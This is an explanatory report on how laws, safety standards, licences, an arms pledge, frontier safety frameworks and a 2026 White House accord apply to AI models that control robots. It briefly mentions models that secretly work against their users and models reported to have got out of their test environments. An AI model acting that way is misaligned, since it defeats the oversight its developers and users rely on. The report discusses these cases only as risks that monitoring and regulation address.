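California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 2,400 times as many as the imaginary VLA needed. California requires the largest developers of these models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties from a company that doesn't. California's law makes no exception for open weights.

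California counts the developer's later fine-tuning as well as the original training. A small robotics company is therefore very unlikely to be covered by the law unless it starts from an enormous model. A company that already trains models on that scale could adapt one for robots and remain covered.

A US export rule came closer to determining how a company could release a model. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025. It would have required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models, again those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted weights that anyone could download. Publishing a model would therefore have been easier than sending a private copy to one foreign partner. The department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, and no VLA discussed here is known to have come near the threshold.

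### The robot as a machine

The AI Act also regulates high-risk AI systems, and until July 2026 robot makers faced having to meet both those rules and the EU's machinery rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, replaced this arrangement with one based mainly on machinery law, as two lawyers, Ahmadi and Haas (2026), had expected in May.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must make sure it meets the regulation's health and safety requirements, which cover software and autonomous behaviour as well as moving parts.

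The Commission has to add the requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. Robot makers may have to follow the new machinery rules for about a year and a half before these detailed AI requirements apply, though the general safety requirements will still apply during that time. EUROGIP points out that the effect of the reform depends on what the Commission writes.

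The new requirements have to reflect a list of articles from the AI Act that cover risk management, training data, logs, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list doesn't include Article 25, which deals with the information that suppliers of AI components owe to the maker of a high-risk system. A robot maker might therefore have to show that a model's training data was suitable without having a right to ask the model's developer about it. A customer of Physical Intelligence could put that right in its contract, but someone who downloaded π0.5 would have only the information the company chose to publish.

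An AI system can be high-risk if it is a "safety component", a term the European Union narrowed in July. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, and software meant purely for automation or convenience has none. But a component without a safety function is still a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. A VLA that folds towels has no safety function, yet a bad command could swing the robot's arm into someone. The robot maker can strengthen its case that the VLA isn't a safety component by fitting separate limits on speed and force, so that a bad command can't do serious harm.

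ER 2 is a harder case because it can halt a humanoid when a person comes near. That looks like a safety function, but Google forbids customers to use the model for safety-critical work. Whether a model counts as a safety component depends partly on the provider's stated intention, so the ban may help Google argue that ER 2 isn't one. A robot maker that relied on ER 2 to stop the robot anyway would then be responsible for that use.

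The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk AI on 19 May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The definition of a safety component changed two months later, so robot makers cannot rely on the guidelines until the Commission publishes the final version.

Some robots stay under the AI Act because they also count as something other than machinery, such as a medical device. Sidley's *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption* gives the example of a surgical robot. The AI that controls the arm's force might fall under machinery law, while the AI that recognises tissue belongs to a medical device. Having a motorised arm therefore doesn't exempt the whole robot from the AI Act.

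A robot's manufacturer has the same duties whether it paid for the AI model or downloaded it under a free licence. A company that loads new weights onto a finished robot can become subject to those duties too, if the change creates a danger the manufacturer hadn't foreseen. National authorities can order a dangerous machine off the market.

### Security faults and injuries

Two other EU laws distinguish between software that a company supplies as part of its business and software that people share freely.

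The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most products that contain software, including robots. Manufacturers have to design them securely and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Most of the Act's requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a fault in their product. Laflamme's discovery of faults in Unitree's G1 would not have triggered that duty by itself, because he was a researcher testing robots, not an intruder. After December 2027, a company selling new robots with such faults in the EU would have to fix the faults and tell users about the updates.

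The Act doesn't apply to free software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it has lighter rules for foundations and similar bodies that look after open-source projects. A university that posts a VLA is probably exempt, but a company that posts one to attract customers may not be. The Act also describes software as computer code, so it is unclear whether a bare file of weights counts as software.

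The new Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, sets out who pays when a defective product hurts someone. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective. This presumption would matter in a case against a company like Figure, which holds the model, the robot and the logs.

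The directive, too, exempts free software that isn't part of a commercial activity. If a care-home robot using an exempt model drops a patient, the patient can sue the robot's manufacturer, which can't avoid liability by blaming the free software it built in. If the model came from a company, the patient may be able to sue that company as well, as the maker of a defective component. Runway gives Praxis-1 away but invites users to hire its robotics team, and a court could reasonably call that a commercial activity.

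This gives a company a modest reason to keep control of its model, because if it publishes the weights, it may face claims over copies it can't correct. But anyone who makes major changes to a product becomes responsible for the changed version, so the original developer would not automatically have to pay for harm caused by every fine-tuned version. The directive is too new for any court to have applied it to a robot model.

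### Why a safety certificate stays with the robot

Safety standards are mostly voluntary, though customers, insurers and regulators often expect manufacturers to follow them. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose February 2025 revision was the first in 14 years. The American version, R15.06-2025, followed in September.

The revised standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" for a machine that can work beside people. According to *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* (Reichwein, 2026), the standard's writers concluded that only a particular application can be safe or unsafe. A slow arm that might be harmless when it hands someone a sponge could be dangerous when it hands them a chisel. An assessor therefore looks at the arm, the gripper, the object, the speed, the layout of the room and where people stand.

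An assessor couldn't measure impact force from a file of weights alone, because the file has no mass, speed or reach. Google showed one version of Gemini Robotics 2 running on a humanoid with two different kinds of hand, and on a stationary two-armed robot. For these setups, Reichwein counts three sets of forces and of places where a person could get pinched. The weights can move to a new body within hours, but somebody has to repeat the safety work for that body.

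ISO 10218 assumes that a robot stays upright when it stops, but a humanoid may fall over. Standards bodies are preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance. It was still a working draft at the end of July 2026, although companies were already selling humanoids.

Reichwein concludes that models which transfer easily between robots make deployment harder, because people will move them faster than anyone can check the result. He runs a company that sells an approach to this problem, and he somewhat overstates the difficulty. A manufacturer can put fixed limits on speed and force into a separate controller that the model can't override. It can then install a new model without repeating every test, because the arm still can't hit any harder than before. Reichwein himself recommends such a layer, with fixed rules and no AI.

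Fixed limits can't stop a robot from gently handing a knife to a baby, so the manufacturer has to repeat its checks for that kind of mistake whenever the model or the task changes.

None of this requires a developer to publish or withhold a model. But it limits what the developer can promise, because a certificate for one customer's robot would not cover another's. Reichwein says he would soften his view if ISO 25785-1 required new checks whenever a model moved to a different robot body.

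### Limits in licences and terms of use

ER 2 runs on Google's servers, so Google can close a customer's account if it discovers that the customer has broken its ban on safety-critical uses, such as healthcare. But Google may not be able to tell from the requests alone whether a robot is carrying trays in a canteen or in a hospital. No public case shows how strictly Google interprets the ban.

Apache 2.0, the licence for Praxis-1 and Isaac 0.5, does not restrict how the models are used. Someone can use them in a hospital, a lorry or a weapon without breaking the licence, although the law may forbid it.

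A licence can offer weights for free but forbid some uses. Google's terms for the earlier Gemma models list prohibited uses, and anyone who shares an adapted version has to pass that list on. The terms may therefore apply to users of a VLA that another company built from Gemma, as the label on the converted π0.5 weights suggests. To enforce them, Google would have to discover the misuse and sue someone it may not be able to identify. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since training produces them automatically. Normally only the company that owns the rights can enforce such a licence, so a person injured by a forbidden use would have to rely on other law.

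A use limit works best against an identifiable company that has something to lose by breaking it. A hospital supplier would probably read ER 2's terms and choose another model, while a stalker would ignore them.

### The promise not to arm robots

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to weaponise their mobile robots or the software that makes those robots work, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible and to look for technical features that would make arming a robot harder. The signatories did not object to the existing technologies that countries use to defend themselves.

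Nobody can enforce the letter, because it has no inspector, penalty or complaints procedure. A government could treat a broken promise to customers as deceptive advertising, but this promise lets the company decide when a review is possible.

In May 2024 the Chinese army displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia, and observers identified it as a Unitree model. Unitree has said that it doesn't sell to the army, but an army can buy a robot through a dealer and attach a rifle itself. If that happened, Unitree kept its side of the promise, but this didn't stop the robot from being armed.

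The pledge would be even weaker for model weights that anyone can download. A company that sells robots can at least ask who the buyer is, refuse a suspicious order or stop sending spare parts. Open Robotics signed the letter although its best-known product, the Robot Operating System, is free software that anyone, including an army, can download. It could promise not to build weapons itself, but it could not guarantee that others would keep its software out of them.

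The signatories made robots or general robot software, and the letter came out before the first VLA. If Boston Dynamics or Agility Robotics trained a VLA for its robots, the promise about software would cover it. Physical Intelligence, Generalist, Runway, Google and NVIDIA did not sign. A developer that rents out a model could make a stronger promise than most signatories, because it could write the ban into its contracts and cut off a customer that broke it.

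### No threshold for physical skill

Several large AI developers have frontier safety frameworks that list the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how Google's framework worked in November 2025. Google first looks for ways a model could help cause severe harm. It then identifies the smallest set of abilities each would require, which it calls a critical capability level. It tests new models against lower alert thresholds to get a warning before they reach that level.

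Google's framework covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; AI research; and harmful manipulation. Google was also exploring the risk that a model might secretly work against the people using it. None of these areas had a threshold for controlling a robot. The section on manipulation mentioned physical harm, but only as something that might happen after a model had persuaded a person to act.

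The thresholds have had some practical use. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in Google's older cybersecurity test but completed none of the 13 in the newer one from start to finish. These results set off the cyber alert. Google judged that the model hadn't reached the critical level but kept extra protections in place. The on-device VLA's progress on an unfamiliar robot arm would not have set off any alert, because the framework had none for physical skill.

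OpenAI's April 2025 framework likewise tracked biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself, but not robots. Companies revise these frameworks often, so a later version may add a threshold for robots. Google, for example, had published three versions of its own in 16 months.

Leaving it out has been sensible so far because these frameworks cover harm on a very large scale, and one badly controlled household robot can't injure thousands of people. A model that ran many unfamiliar robots without supervision could cause harm on that scale. Google could set a threshold at, say, 97 percent of tasks completed on robots the model wasn't trained on, with an alert well below that.

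In its work on biological risk, Google considered early results from an outside trial in which beginners did laboratory work, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Developers could measure the danger of a robot model in a similar way, by giving two groups of beginners the same robot and the same harmless tasks. One group would use the new model, and the other would use remote control or an older open model. If the first group did no better, publishing the new model would probably add little risk.

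Google decides whether a model has reached one of its levels, though it also considers findings from outside testers. California can now penalise a very large developer that breaks its own published framework, which makes such promises somewhat firmer. But the company still chooses most of what goes into the framework. Google never set a threshold for robots, so the state can't penalise it for ignoring one. Most robotics start-ups are too small for the law to cover.

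### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI. Of the signatories, Google and NVIDIA develop vision-language-action models (VLAs). Figure, Physical Intelligence and Generalist did not sign, and Elon Musk signed for xAI, not for Tesla, which makes Optimus.

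The two-page text sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it too. A committee of the company's board should oversee all of this and make sure that problems are fixed.

The accord lists the risks as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into technical systems or gain access to them in unintended ways. It doesn't mention robots, but the last risk could involve them, since a general AI model that took over someone's humanoid would have broken into a technical system. The clause on that risk responds to failures that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had already reported, in which models got out of their test environments.

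The accord has no separate rule for open weights. NVIDIA can test a GR00T model before publishing it and have an auditor check those tests, but it can't monitor what the model does afterwards on other people's robots. If NVIDIA took the promise to monitor deployed models literally and counted GR00T as a frontier model, it would have a reason to stop publishing the weights. NVIDIA seems more likely to decide that a robot model with a few billion parameters isn't a frontier model.

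No outside authority can enforce any of these commitments. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, so each company can choose its own auditor and method. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he has resisted calls for more government oversight. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows that the measures might one day become law. Until then, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments unless it publishes its auditor's findings.
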